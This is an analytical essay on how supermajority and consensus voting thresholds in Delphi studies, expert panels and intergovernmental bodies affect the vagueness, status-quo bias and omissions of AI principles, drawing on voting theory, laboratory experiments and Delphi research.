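# How supermajority consensus procedures shape the content of AI principles

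## Agreement thresholds and the three effects attributed to them

AI principles are short public statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as that its workings should be open to inspection or that someone should answer for the harm it causes. Companies, governments, universities, professional societies and international organisations issue them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents in *Artificial Intelligence*, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental or supranational organisations eight. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) later analysed 200 documents from 37 countries in *Worldwide AI ethics*.

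Many of these documents bind nobody. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a Recommendation that 193 countries accepted. Both are political commitments without legal force, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

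Conferences, expert panels and assemblies of governments need a rule for deciding which AI principles to adopt, and they often choose a strict one. The agreement threshold is the share of participants who must support a statement before the group adopts it. Any threshold above one half is a supermajority, and 70% to 90% is typical. The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Governments often go further and adopt only statements to which none of them formally objects.

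Critics attribute three effects to supermajority thresholds: the adopted text becomes vague, stays close to what everyone had already accepted, or leaves out whatever the participants disputed. All three charges are plausible, but texts that never had to pass a strict vote often have the same faults, so it takes some care to show that the threshold is the cause.

### Four procedures

A Delphi study surveys experts over several rounds. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, define it by anonymity, repetition and controlled feedback. Traditionally, the participants propose the statements themselves in the first round, but organisers often draw them from a literature review instead. Participants then rate each statement, often on a nine-point scale, see how their rating compares with the group's, and may revise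 it. The organisers should set the threshold for consensus beforehand, though there is no accepted standard for it. Some also cap dissent with a "70/15" rule, which requires at least 70% in favour and fewer than 15% against. For example, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, asked 14 experts how established principles of research ethics apply to trials of AI that screens patients without a specialist present, and counted 80% agreement as consensus.

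In an expert panel vote, the members discuss a draft, settle its wording and then vote on it. Medical societies write many of their guidelines this way. *Making useful clinical guidelines*, which sets out a radiology society's rules, requires 80% of the group to agree or strongly agree. The group may reword a failing statement and vote again, with a suggested limit of three attempts. A statement that still fails may appear in the guideline's discussion section but not among its recommendations. Some panels vote anonymously, so the distinction between panel votes and Delphi studies is not always clear. The World Health Organization prefers general agreement to counting votes. According to WHO's *Introduction to guidelines*, its panels can put minor disagreements in a remarks section and use a two-thirds vote if they cannot agree.

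Governments usually work by no-objection consensus, which means adopting a text without a vote when no participant formally objects. If 192 states accept a text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains. This differs from unanimity because a delegation can dislike parts of a text but let it through and state its reservations. Chairs have not always honoured a lone objection. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts how the president of the 2010 Cancún climate conference declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection. The most demanding version adds line-by-line approval, in which delegates must agree to each sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, approves its summaries this way, counting silence in the room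 as assent. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, IPCC delegates comment on a disputed sentence and the scientists reply. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they go into an informal huddle with the scientists; if many do, two government delegates chair a separate contact group. If there is still no agreement, the sentence can stay with the disagreement on record, or the governments can agree to delete it.

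Public input works differently, since nobody has to negotiate. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes how users of the online platforms Polis and Remesh submit statements and rate each other's. Organisers can then use the statements that win broad agreement as principles. Many statements don't win it. For example, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a Polis exercise on principles for an AI model in which two groups of participants strongly disagreed about whether "AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities".

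### Why organisers want high thresholds

One reason for a high threshold is legitimacy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that those who set principles for AI should look for ones that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Otherwise, some people impose their values on others. His argument doesn't set a specific percentage, but a principle that 52% of a group supports is further from this ideal than one that 90% supports.

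Compliance matters most where a text has no legal force. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and the United Nations reasons that states are less likely to carry out a resolution they did not vote for. The Assembly now adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus. The same reasoning applies to the OECD and UNESCO texts, although it is the UN's explanation of its own practice and not a measurement of compliance.

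High thresholds also protect minorities. Under simple majority rule, the sponsors of a text can ignore everyone whose votes they do not need. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats sufficient support and minority protection as separate reasons for society to withhold consent from an option. An 80% threshold guarantees broad support, but a minority can block a statement only if it makes up more than a fifth of the participants. Under no-objection consensus, a single participant can block it. The protected minority can also be powerful. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, the larger, more influential states originally favoured consensus because developing countries could outvote them, according to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*

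Finally, broad agreement is a signal to outsiders. A treaty that no state blocks looks global. Torres (2026) gives a similar reason in *A call to join a collective effort on AI evaluation* for starting a Delphi study on how to test AI systems: good frameworks exist, but none becomes the standard without a shared reference point. The signal's value depends on the statement, however, because outsiders learn very little from near-unanimous support for one that rules nothing out.

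### Vagueness, status-quo wording and omission

An invented example helps to keep the three effects apart. Suppose that someone proposes this principle to a conference:

> Before releasing a powerful AI system, its developer must let an independent laboratory test it for dangerous abilities, and must publish the results.

Suppose a draft principle requires developers of powerful AI systems to disclose their test results. Several participants object, and the conference instead adopts "Powerful AI systems should undergo appropriate testing before release." The new wording is vague, in the sense that people with opposed policies can each accept it as supporting their own. A company that runs a few private checks can cite it, and so can a campaigner who wants government licences. To measure vagueness, a researcher can show a sentence to readers with opposed policies and ask each whether their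 own policy satisfies it. If they all say yes, the sentence does not settle their disagreement. The original draft would not count as vague by this measure, because a developer who keeps the results secret cannot claim to follow it.

Corrêa and colleagues discuss two government papers from an earlier review that both deal with privacy but treat consent differently. A Chinese white paper accepts that AI can gather more information from people than they have consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper wants the public to understand enough to consent effectively. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, includes a scoring guide which warns that an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support and low quality. In *Ethics of AI*, Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021) reviewed 27 studies and listed vague principles among the significant obstacles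 to using AI ethics in practice. The IPCC (2024), however, maintains in its fact sheet that line-by-line approval helps make statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". The process can make some sentences vaguer and others clearer, which is a reason to measure its effect on each sentence separately.

The conference might instead have agreed on "Developers must carry out every test that existing law requires before release." A lawyer could spell out exactly what this means, but it adds no duty. Status-quo wording like this requires nothing beyond existing law, practice or previously agreed text. A researcher can detect it by comparing the new text with the older ones and counting the obligations that appear only in the new one. Such wording can be built from what diplomats call "agreed language", which, as the advocacy group C-Fam explains in *The Importance of Consensus at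 the UN*, is the wording of a resolution that states have already adopted by consensus. Reused wording can still create new commitments. The G20 group of large economies took its AI principles from the OECD's, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, but the commitment was new for G20 governments outside the OECD, such as China and India. A researcher comparing texts therefore has to record who had accepted the earlier one.

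The conference may instead drop the subject, leaving nothing about testing in its final list. Omission occurs when an issue that somebody proposed or debated is absent from the final text. It can also be partial, as when the duty to test survives but the duty to publish is dropped. Measuring omission requires comparing the proposed items with the adopted ones, which is possible only if the group kept its records. Nichol and colleagues print the statements that divided their panel. The panel behind *Expert consensus on neuro‐musculoskeletal functional reconstruction for post‐stroke spastic hemiplegia* excluded items that failed twice, but the original file of item-by-item votes was no longer available when the paper was being finished. Even a complete voting record can leave out issues that were dropped before voting began. De Pryck observes that governments at the IPCC dispute terms in the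 outline before the scientists write anything, and that scientists may censor themselves when they expect a government to refuse a statement.

The same objection can lead a group to make a sentence vaguer, return to older text or drop the item. A study that counts only deleted items may therefore find a strict threshold harmless even though it has damaged the wording of the items that remain.

### Rival explanations and a fair test

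Who is on the panel can matter as much as the consensus rule. In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, 55 of 63 items passed an 80% threshold. Of the 27 people in the final round, 21 were from Portugal and eight worked for technology companies, and a different panel might have passed a different list. Panel size matters too, since five people reach unanimity much more easily than 95, as Logullo and colleagues point out.

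Whoever drafts the statements also shapes the result. Nichol and colleagues deliberately chose statements that brought out tensions between ethical principles. A team that wanted agreement could have picked less contentious statements from the same answers, and nearly all of them would have met the same 80% threshold.

Vagueness may also result from the breadth of what a principle covers. A principle meant to cover spam filters, medical devices and weapons has to use general words whatever the voting rule, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* even calls vagueness intrinsic to any attempt to guide future conduct by rules or principles. Omissions may also have causes other than the threshold. Corrêa and colleagues report that an earlier review of 21 AI guidelines, including some from Google, Microsoft and IBM, found little attention to labour rights, military uses or long-term risks. A company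 writing its own guidelines does not need a supermajority of outsiders to agree, so a gap in a conference's text is not by itself evidence that the conference's threshold caused it.

Legal force may also affect wording, in either direction. Because no court will enforce a recommendation, governments may accept bold wording in it, or they may tolerate vague wording. Comparing a binding treaty with a voluntary set of principles therefore confounds the effect of legal force with the effect of any difference in how the two were adopted.

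In other cases, the text was agreeable from the start. *Handheld Ultrasound* set an 80% threshold for its seven recommendations, and all 17 panel members voted for every one. None needed rewording, so a simple majority would have adopted the same text. The threshold may still have influenced the text earlier, if the drafters wrote only what they expected to pass. It might be possible to tell from the first drafts, but not from the final vote.

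A proper test keeps the issue, the participants and the starting draft the same and changes only the threshold. Such cases are rare, but the Arms Trade Treaty comes close. A UN conference failed to adopt it by consensus in March 2013 because Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. So the threshold decided whether the treaty was adopted. The case shows much less about how the threshold affects content, because the negotiators had written the text while every state could still block it. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* supposes that some treaties would have read differently without the consensus procedure, but says this is a guess.

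An easier method is to apply several thresholds to one set of ratings. Of the 15 statements that Nichol and colleagues print from their second survey, nine reached 80% agreement. A 60% threshold would have added two more, including a call for a new ethical framework for AI trials, which was perhaps the largest departure from existing practice on the list. The remaining four split the panel about evenly and would fail under almost any supermajority. This result is suggestive, but only ten people rated the statements. Because the method keeps the wording fixed, it can show which statements a higher threshold excludes, but not whether it makes statements vaguer. People who know they need 80% agreement may write a different sentence from people who need 60%, and researchers can observe this only by having groups draft or bargain under different rules.

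## What voting theory predicts and what laboratory groups do

Voting theorists usually assume that a group's members know what they want, then work out which proposals can beat the existing rule. Suppose the eleven members of a committee disagree about how strictly governments should make companies test AI systems before release. Strictness runs from 0 (no testing) to 10 (a government licence for every system). One member wants 0, another wants 1, and so on up to 10. The existing rule is at 2. Each member votes for a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the existing rule is, and against it otherwise.

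A proposal to raise strictness from 2 to p wins the votes of members whose ideals are above the midpoint between 2 and p. To get six votes, it must win over the member whose ideal is 5, so p must be below 8. To get eight votes, it must win over the member whose ideal is 3, so p must be below 4. The ninth vote would have to come from the member whose ideal is 2, who will reject any change because the current rule already matches that ideal. Proposals to weaken the rule can get at most two votes, from the members at 0 and 1.

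| Votes needed | Share of the eleven | What can pass if the existing rule is 2 | What can pass if there is no rule (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | above 2 and below 8 | above 0 and below 10 |
| 7 | 64% | above 2 and below 6 | above 0 and below 8 |
| 8 | 73% | above 2 and below 4 | above 0 and below 6 |
| 9 | 82% | nothing | above 0 and below 4 |
| 10 | 91% | nothing | above 0 and below 2 |
| 11 | 100% | nothing | nothing |

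Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% blocks all reform in this committee, because it requires nine votes instead of eight. But if no testing rule exists, nearly everyone wants some change, and a weak rule passes even at a 90% threshold. A high threshold best protects an existing rule when one of the more reluctant members is already content with it.

When nothing can pass, the committee can either publish a sentence that restates the existing rule or leave testing out. The two options are equivalent in the model because strictness stays at 2 either way.

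The text "Systems should undergo appropriate testing" has no fixed place on the scale. If each member takes "appropriate" to mean their own ideal, the member at 0 thinks the sentence requires nothing, and the member at 10 thinks it requires licences. Ten of the eleven members prefer it to the existing rule, and the member at 2 is indifferent. It therefore passes at a 90% threshold, and also under no-objection consensus unless the indifferent member objects.

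The same ten members would also vote for the vague sentence under simple majority rule. In this model, a high threshold favors vague wording only by blocking specific alternatives. Under majority rule, a drafter who wants strictness 7 can get it with six votes and has no reason to settle for "appropriate testing". If nine votes are needed, no specific increase can pass, and the vague sentence is the only new text the drafter can get.

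This result holds only if members trust their own reading. If they all expect a regulator to interpret "appropriate" as strictness 5, they will vote as if the text said 5, and the proposal will get only seven votes. Voluntary principles usually have no official interpreter, so members can more easily keep their own readings. Some members may also dislike vagueness itself, perhaps because a company cannot plan around it, and the model does not include this.

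Groups can also get around a disagreement by becoming more specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, "they move to a level of greater particularity". For example, a committee might be split over whether safety matters more than innovation but agree that a laboratory should test a certain diagnostic system before hospitals use it. One member might support the test to protect patients' rights and another because of insurance costs. The resulting text would be concrete but would leave out these reasons.

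Sunstein's account fits courts well because they have a case to decide. A medical panel that has to advise for or against a particular scan is in a similar position. A conference on AI principles usually sets out to write abstractions, so it is less likely to avoid disagreement this way.

### Statements that contradict one another

A list of principles contains many statements, and a group can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Consider these three:

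- Companies must publish the results of all their safety tests.
- The results of some safety tests show how to misuse a system.
- Companies must never publish anything that shows how to misuse a system.

Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are inconsistent. Suppose a committee of nine divides into three groups of three, and each group accepts a different pair. Each statement then has six supporters, or two thirds of the committee. Under simple majority rule, the committee adopts all three and publishes a contradiction.

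*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows how high a threshold must be to prevent this. A minimal contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. If the largest minimal contradiction on the list has k statements, then any threshold above (k − 1)/k keeps the adopted text consistent. Here k is three, so the threshold must exceed two thirds.

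The proof counts votes. Suppose that n people vote, that each statement needs m votes, and that the group adopts all k statements of a minimal contradiction. Those statements received at least k × m votes in total. Each voter is consistent and so accepted at most k − 1 of them, which limits the total to n × (k − 1). So k × m is at most n × (k − 1), which means m/n is at most (k − 1)/k. A threshold above (k − 1)/k therefore prevents the group from adopting the contradiction. Smaller contradictions need lower thresholds, so a threshold that prevents the largest prevents them all. A lower threshold can fail, because the voters could divide into k nearly equal groups that each reject a different statement, as the committee of nine did.

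If the committee of nine requires seven votes instead of six, it avoids the contradiction by adopting none of the three statements, so readers learn nothing about what companies should do with dangerous test results. Dietrich and List note that unanimity always guarantees consistency, but "at the expense of significant incompleteness".

The usual supermajority thresholds also don't guarantee that the adopted statements are consistent. Five statements that are inconsistent as a set can each win exactly 80% support if each fifth of the group rejects a different one. The same can happen with ten statements at 90% support.

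A consistent text can also commit the group to something it never agreed to. Suppose a panel of ten needs eight votes to adopt a statement. Eight members accept that companies must publish all their test results, and eight accept that some results show how to misuse a system, but only six accept both. Together, the two statements imply that companies must sometimes publish instructions for misuse. If only six members accept this conclusion, the panel cannot adopt it separately. Readers will draw it anyway and assume that it has 80% support when it has 60%. Dietrich and List prove that when k is three or more, only unanimity guarantees that a group accepts everything that follows from what it has adopted.

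A group can easily avoid these problems by wording its principles vaguely. "Companies should be suitably open" and "Companies should take care with dangerous information" do not contradict each other, so the group can adopt both at any voting threshold.

Organisers could avoid some of these problems by voting on statements in combination, but they would lose the simplicity of judging each one by itself. Dong and colleagues prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only kind of rule that decides on each option independently, treats all voters alike, treats equally valued options alike, and never rejects an option because it gained approval. But the result depends only on the share of people who approve. A statement that 25% of a panel rejects will fail at an 80% threshold, whether the opponents are scattered people with mild doubts or a cohesive minority that ranks it near the bottom.

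One proposal would give minorities blocking power in proportion to their size, so that a fifth of the voters could block the fifth of the options they like least. An older result by the economist Hervé Moulin shows that giving minorities more power than this risks blocking every option.

Competing drafts of the same statement cause a related problem. Suppose that a third of a group prefers draft A to B and B to C, another third prefers B to C and C to A, and the rest prefer C to A and A to B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The group could replace one draft with another indefinitely, so the result depends on when the chair stops the voting. Dietrich and List show that the quota theorem also covers these cycles. With k drafts, a threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents them, which means more than 90% for ten drafts.

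Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a much lower threshold is enough if opinion in the group is not too polarised. They represented each member's ideal draft as a point in a space with one dimension for every issue, and assumed that each member prefers whichever draft is closer to their own point. They also assumed that the points don't form separate clumps, and are either spread evenly or thin out gradually from the middle. A 64% threshold then prevents cycles, however many issues there are, because any draft that wins 64% of the votes must also win the vote of an imaginary member who holds the average ideal. A cycle would require that member to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for anyone with consistent preferences.

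The figure of 64% comes from geometry. If voters' ideal positions are spread evenly over a triangle, no alternative can get more than five ninths of the votes against the triangle's centre of gravity. Adding issues raises this worst case, but never above 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

The theorem supports a threshold of about 64%, but not one of 80% or 90%. Once a group of this kind is safe from cycles, a higher threshold only increases the number of existing texts that nobody can amend. The theorem doesn't cover groups with a deep split. The three equal blocs above will cycle at any threshold up to two thirds.

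### The least enthusiastic party

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal applied similar reasoning to diplomacy in a book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. According to his law of the least ambitious programme, states that need everyone's agreement and consider a measure only on its merits will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law assumes that states think about consequences and care only about their own gains. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, accept the logic but argue that it applies less often than many scholars suppose. The voting rule itself is common. In a database of international environmental regimes that they cite, states used unanimity or consensus in practice in 79% of cases, although the treaties specified it in only 47%.

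The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the talks fail. Underdal's law fits negotiations in which each state would otherwise act independently. If an earlier agreement would stay in force, a veto protects that agreement, whether it is weak or strong. In the committee of eleven, unanimity stops the members at 0 and 1 from weakening the existing rule and the others from strengthening it.

Hovi and Sprinz give an example from the European Union's 1996–97 treaty conference, where a UK-led group of governments proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice. The change needed unanimity and failed, so the less ambitious programme lost. Sanctions on Iraq worked similarly. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed them in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could keep them in force. By the same logic, a bold sentence in a set of AI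 principles may be hard to weaken later if negotiators treat the earlier text as their starting point.

Underdal later added that a reluctant state has a real veto only if it is pivotal, meaning that the agreement cannot go ahead without it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force without the United States.

The condition that states consider each measure on its own merits rules out trading. Suppose one bloc of states gains 3 from a duty to test AI systems and loses 1 from a duty to share computing power with poorer countries, while another bloc gains 3 from sharing and loses 1 from testing. Each bloc would veto the duty that hurts it if the two were considered separately, but adopting both leaves each bloc better off by 2. Governments can make this trade because they approve a whole text. Experts in a Delphi study can't, because they rate statements separately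 and anonymously, so they may drop statements that negotiators would have kept.

Persuasion can matter a great deal when a few votes decide the outcome. If somebody convinces the member at 2 to want strictness 4, nine members will support any rule between 2 and 4, and modest reform can then pass at an 80% threshold. Underdal acknowledged that arguments, side payments and political pressure can move a reluctant party.

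Hovi and Sprinz describe two European cases from the 1980s. In negotiations over pollution from large combustion plants, which required unanimity, the UK was the least ambitious government. Other governments compensated its allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions. In negotiations over catalytic converters, the coalition of reluctant countries was large enough to hold out, and talks on small cars stalled. Ministers could agree on an ambitious policy after the rule changed from unanimity to majority voting. The second case is unusually close to a test of changing only the voting threshold, although Hovi and Sprinz say that other factors also helped produce the agreement.

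Some participants let a text pass only because they would rather have a text than none. *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2005) models a group choosing between two alternatives, in which everyone prefers agreement to disagreement and members can declare themselves neutral to avoid deadlock. There is always a stable outcome in which the majority pushes its alternative more aggressively than the minority does. So a vote with no recorded opposition, or delegates' silence during line-by-line approval, may partly reflect fear of ending without an agreement.

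The order of voting can reverse the prediction. Suppose two states with ideals of 6 and 8 must both agree, and the existing rule is 2. Each would accept the other's ideal rather than keep the existing rule. If the chair puts 8 to the vote first, the state that wants 6 can veto it, knowing the other will then have to accept 6. If the chair starts with 6, the state that wants 8 can veto it and get 8. Hovi and Sprinz use an example of this form to show that unanimity sometimes produces the most ambitious programme on offer. Order also matters for lists of statements. In the committee of nine, with a threshold of six votes, whichever two of the three statements come up first will pass and exclude the third.

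Drafters also adjust their proposals to the threshold. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that a voting rule affects both which proposal the group votes on and whether a given proposal passes, and that most research on voters with different information has studied only the second effect. In the committee of eleven, a drafter who wants strictness 10 would propose a rule just below 8 if the committee required six votes, and just below 4 if it required eight. Both proposals would pass at the first attempt, so someone who saw only the votes might conclude that the threshold made no difference, even though requiring eight votes had halved the strictness of the rule.

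### Juries, discussion and bargaining

In a laboratory, researchers can change the voting threshold and keep everything else the same. Many of their experiments are about juries, because theory makes a surprising prediction about them. Under a unanimity rule, one juror's vote decides the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror with weak evidence of innocence might therefore reason that, if this vote matters, the others must have seen evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict too. Timothy Feddersen, who developed this argument with Wolfgang Pesendorfer, says in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that unanimity creates "perverse incentives". Compared with majority rule, it may lead juries both to acquit more of the guilty and to convict more of the innocent.

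Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the prediction on groups of three and six. Each group had to guess whether seven of the ten balls in an urn were red or seven were blue. Each participant privately saw one ball and then voted. A group guess of red stood for conviction and required either a majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the session. Some groups took a straw poll before voting.

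When groups vote under unanimity without a straw poll, the theory predicts that people who have seen a blue ball will vote red 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. Participants did so a little over a third of the time in groups of three and just under half of the time in groups of six. They often voted against their own evidence, but this increased less with group size than the theory predicted.

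The verdicts did not follow the theory. It implies that a six-person jury that must be unanimous to convict will convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time, compared with 7% when four votes are enough. In the experiment, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. They could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts by assuming that people make random errors. One mistaken vote to acquit prevents a unanimous conviction, so errors push the group towards acquittal. In a group writing principles, similar errors would favour leaving a statement out.

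*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted simultaneously with juries whose members voted one after another. In theory, the same odd results should appear in both, but participants behaved significantly differently. Experiments with secret, simultaneous ballots may therefore be a poor guide to a meeting in which delegates speak in turn.

Discussion makes the threshold less important, at least when people can learn from each other. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) gave groups a similar guessing task under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. They also varied whether members' interests conflicted and whether members could exchange messages before voting. Without messages, results differed significantly between the rules, in the direction theory predicts. Allowing messages removed most of that difference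 and improved the groups' decisions under all three rules. Participants tended to reveal their private information in public messages, and these messages predicted the group's eventual choice well.

A panel that meets might therefore reach much the same conclusions with a 60% threshold as with an 80% one, while a panel that votes without talking might not. I expect this to hold better for factual questions than for political ones.

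Group members can pool evidence about the colour of an urn by exchanging messages, but messages may help little when people agree on the facts about AI testing and want different laws.

Bargaining experiments study conflicts of this kind, in which there is no correct answer. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg had small groups divide a sum of money under majority rule or unanimity. One member proposed a division and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again. Proposals failed more often under unanimity, so groups lost more money to delay. Their *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2015) compared groups of three and seven and found more delay in the larger groups.

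Miller and Vanberg trace the failures to three causes: more people have to agree, a substantial fraction of participants reject anything below an equal share, and proposers in large groups demand more for themselves relative to an equal share. The first cause alone can have a large effect. If each member other than the proposer independently accepts an offer with a probability of 80%, a proposal passes unanimously 64% of the time in a group of three, but only 26% of the time in a group of seven. If six votes out of seven are enough, it passes 66% of the time. Allowing a single dissenter can therefore make a large difference, which is a reason not to treat an 80% threshold as only slightly milder than no-objection consensus.

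Few experiments test thresholds in that range. Hoffer and Niederjohn, who let groups choose any rule from a leader's sole decision to unanimity, describe a large literature that mostly compares simple majority with unanimity. A bigger limitation is that laboratory groups choose between fixed options or divide money, and rarely write text. A participant who must vote red or blue cannot propose a word like "appropriate" that satisfies both sides. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about delay and bias towards the default, but almost none about vagueness. More direct evidence has to come from groups that work with sentences, such as people rating group statements drafted by a language model, or experts in trials within Delphi studies.

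## Delphi studies: thresholds, feedback and rewording

Delphi studies resemble the writing of principles more than laboratory games do, because real experts rate written items and the organisers keep the ratings. Most research on how the method works comes from medicine, and much of that from projects to agree on a core outcome set. This is a short list of results, such as survival or pain, that every clinical trial for a given condition should measure and report. The organisers use a Delphi study to shorten a long list, so these projects provide good evidence about omission. They provide much less evidence about vagueness, because an item like "passing blood" is only a label and leaves little room for diplomatic wording.

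### From the first list to the final meeting

*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five parallel studies that followed the usual Delphi sequence. In the first round, 777 mental health professionals answered six open questions about how people with schizophrenia function in daily life. Two health professionals matched the answers to categories in an existing World Health Organization classification, changing "inattention", for example, to "attention functions". The organisers kept every category that at least 5% of a panel had raised. In the second round, panellists judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories was relevant. In the third, they saw their own earlier answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each category relevant, then judged each category again.

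Before anybody voted, the classification's terms had replaced the panellists' own words, and the rarest suggestions had disappeared. The largest panel had 352 psychiatrists, so an issue that 17 of them raised would have fallen just short of the 5% cut-off. New ideas are often rare, so a cut-off like this may favour the status quo whatever voting threshold the organisers use later.

Other organisers write the first list themselves. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, describe projects on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. In each, the team drew up a list from published research and patient interviews. A literature review mostly finds what researchers already measure, and the interviews partly correct for this.

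Organisers can also remove items between rounds. In the colorectal project, an item survived the first round only if at least 50% of patients or of professionals rated it 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale, and fewer than 15% of that group rated it 1 to 3. This rule removed 47 of the 93 items before participants had seen each other's ratings, so feedback could not raise support for an item that 45% of each group had rated highly. *Signs and symptoms of disordered eating in pregnancy* describes a slower procedure, in which panellists rated every item at least twice before the organisers could remove it.

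Rewording usually happens at the same stage. In *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, two co-chairs wrote 11 statements with supporting evidence. Experts who disagreed had to explain why, and everyone could suggest better wording. The organisers then revised the statements that had fallen short of 75% agreement and sent them round again. If high thresholds make Delphi statements vaguer, they probably do so during this kind of revision.

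Many projects end with a meeting, which can change the list more than the vote did. *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed two core outcome projects, one on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which a baby's intestines lie outside the abdomen, and the other on the care of newborn babies. In the gastroschisis project, 27 outcomes met the organisers' own definition of consensus, but the final list had only eight. The paper's accuracy figures imply that only three of the eight outcomes with the highest average ratings reached that list. In the newborn project, the meeting followed the ratings much more closely, and ten of the top 12 outcomes reached a final list of 12.

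### How many items a threshold removes

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies. Of these, 98 purported to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. Among the studies that used percentage agreement, the median threshold was 75% and the range was 50% to 97%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares several such reviews. In one, the thresholds ranged from 20% to 100%, and in three, fewer than half of the studies had defined consensus in advance.

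To test how much the definition of consensus matters, Webbe and colleagues applied nine published criteria to the same final-round ratings from their two projects.

| Criterion for keeping an outcome | Gastroschisis: kept out of 87 | Newborn care: kept out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of participants score it over 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Over 70% of each group score it 7–9, and under 15% of each group score it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
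| Over 75% of participants score it 7–9 | 25 | 21 |
| Every group's average score is above 7 | 26 | 24 |
| Over 70% of all participants score it 7–9, and under 15% score it 1–3 | 27 | 24 |
| Over 70% of each group, or 90% of any one group, score it 7–9, and under 15% of each group score it 1–3 | 27 | 20 |
| Over 60% of three groups out of four, including patients or parents, score it 7–9 | 33 | 29 |
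| Over 80% of participants score it 6–9 | 39 | 44 |
| Every group's median score is between 7 and 9 | 39 | 44 |

The people, outcomes and ratings are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the criteria. The loosest criteria kept more than five times as many outcomes as the 90% rule in one project and almost nine times as many in the other. Organisers who choose a criterion after seeing the ratings can therefore largely determine which outcomes are kept. Webbe and colleagues cite evidence that some projects change their criteria during the process.

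How strict a consensus rule is depends on which scores count as agreement as well as on the percentage required. The 80% rule kept many more outcomes than the 75% rule because it counted a score of 6 as support. The 90% rule may have been strict in both respects, since "over 7" seems to exclude a score of 7.

The outcome also depends on whose agreement the rule requires. The 70/15 rule, which also caps low scores, kept 27 and 24 outcomes when it applied to all participants together, but 18 and 15 when every group had to meet it separately. On a hypothetical panel of 80 professionals and 20 patients, an item supported by 72 professionals and four patients would pass a 75% threshold with 76% support, although 16 of the 20 patients did not support it. If each group had to reach 75%, the patients could block it.

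Even the answer scale can change the list. De Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development*, randomly assigned 57 participants to rate 58 outcomes for trials on skin damage caused by incontinence, using either a three-point or a nine-point scale. In the first round, before participants had seen anyone else's answers, the nine-point group rated 24 outcomes as critical and the three-point group rated only 13. A likely reason is that scores of 7, 8 and 9 all count as critical on the longer scale, so someone who considers an outcome only moderately important can choose 7. On the shorter scale, the same person has to choose between the top answer and the middle one.

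These studies show that thresholds and scales strongly affect how much a group omits, but not that the omitted items were controversial. Suppose two items each get high scores from 60% of a panel and fail a 70% threshold. Nearly everyone else gives the first item a middling score, which is lukewarm support, and the second the lowest score, which is a split. Both items are left off the adopted list, so readers can't tell from the list which one divided the panel.

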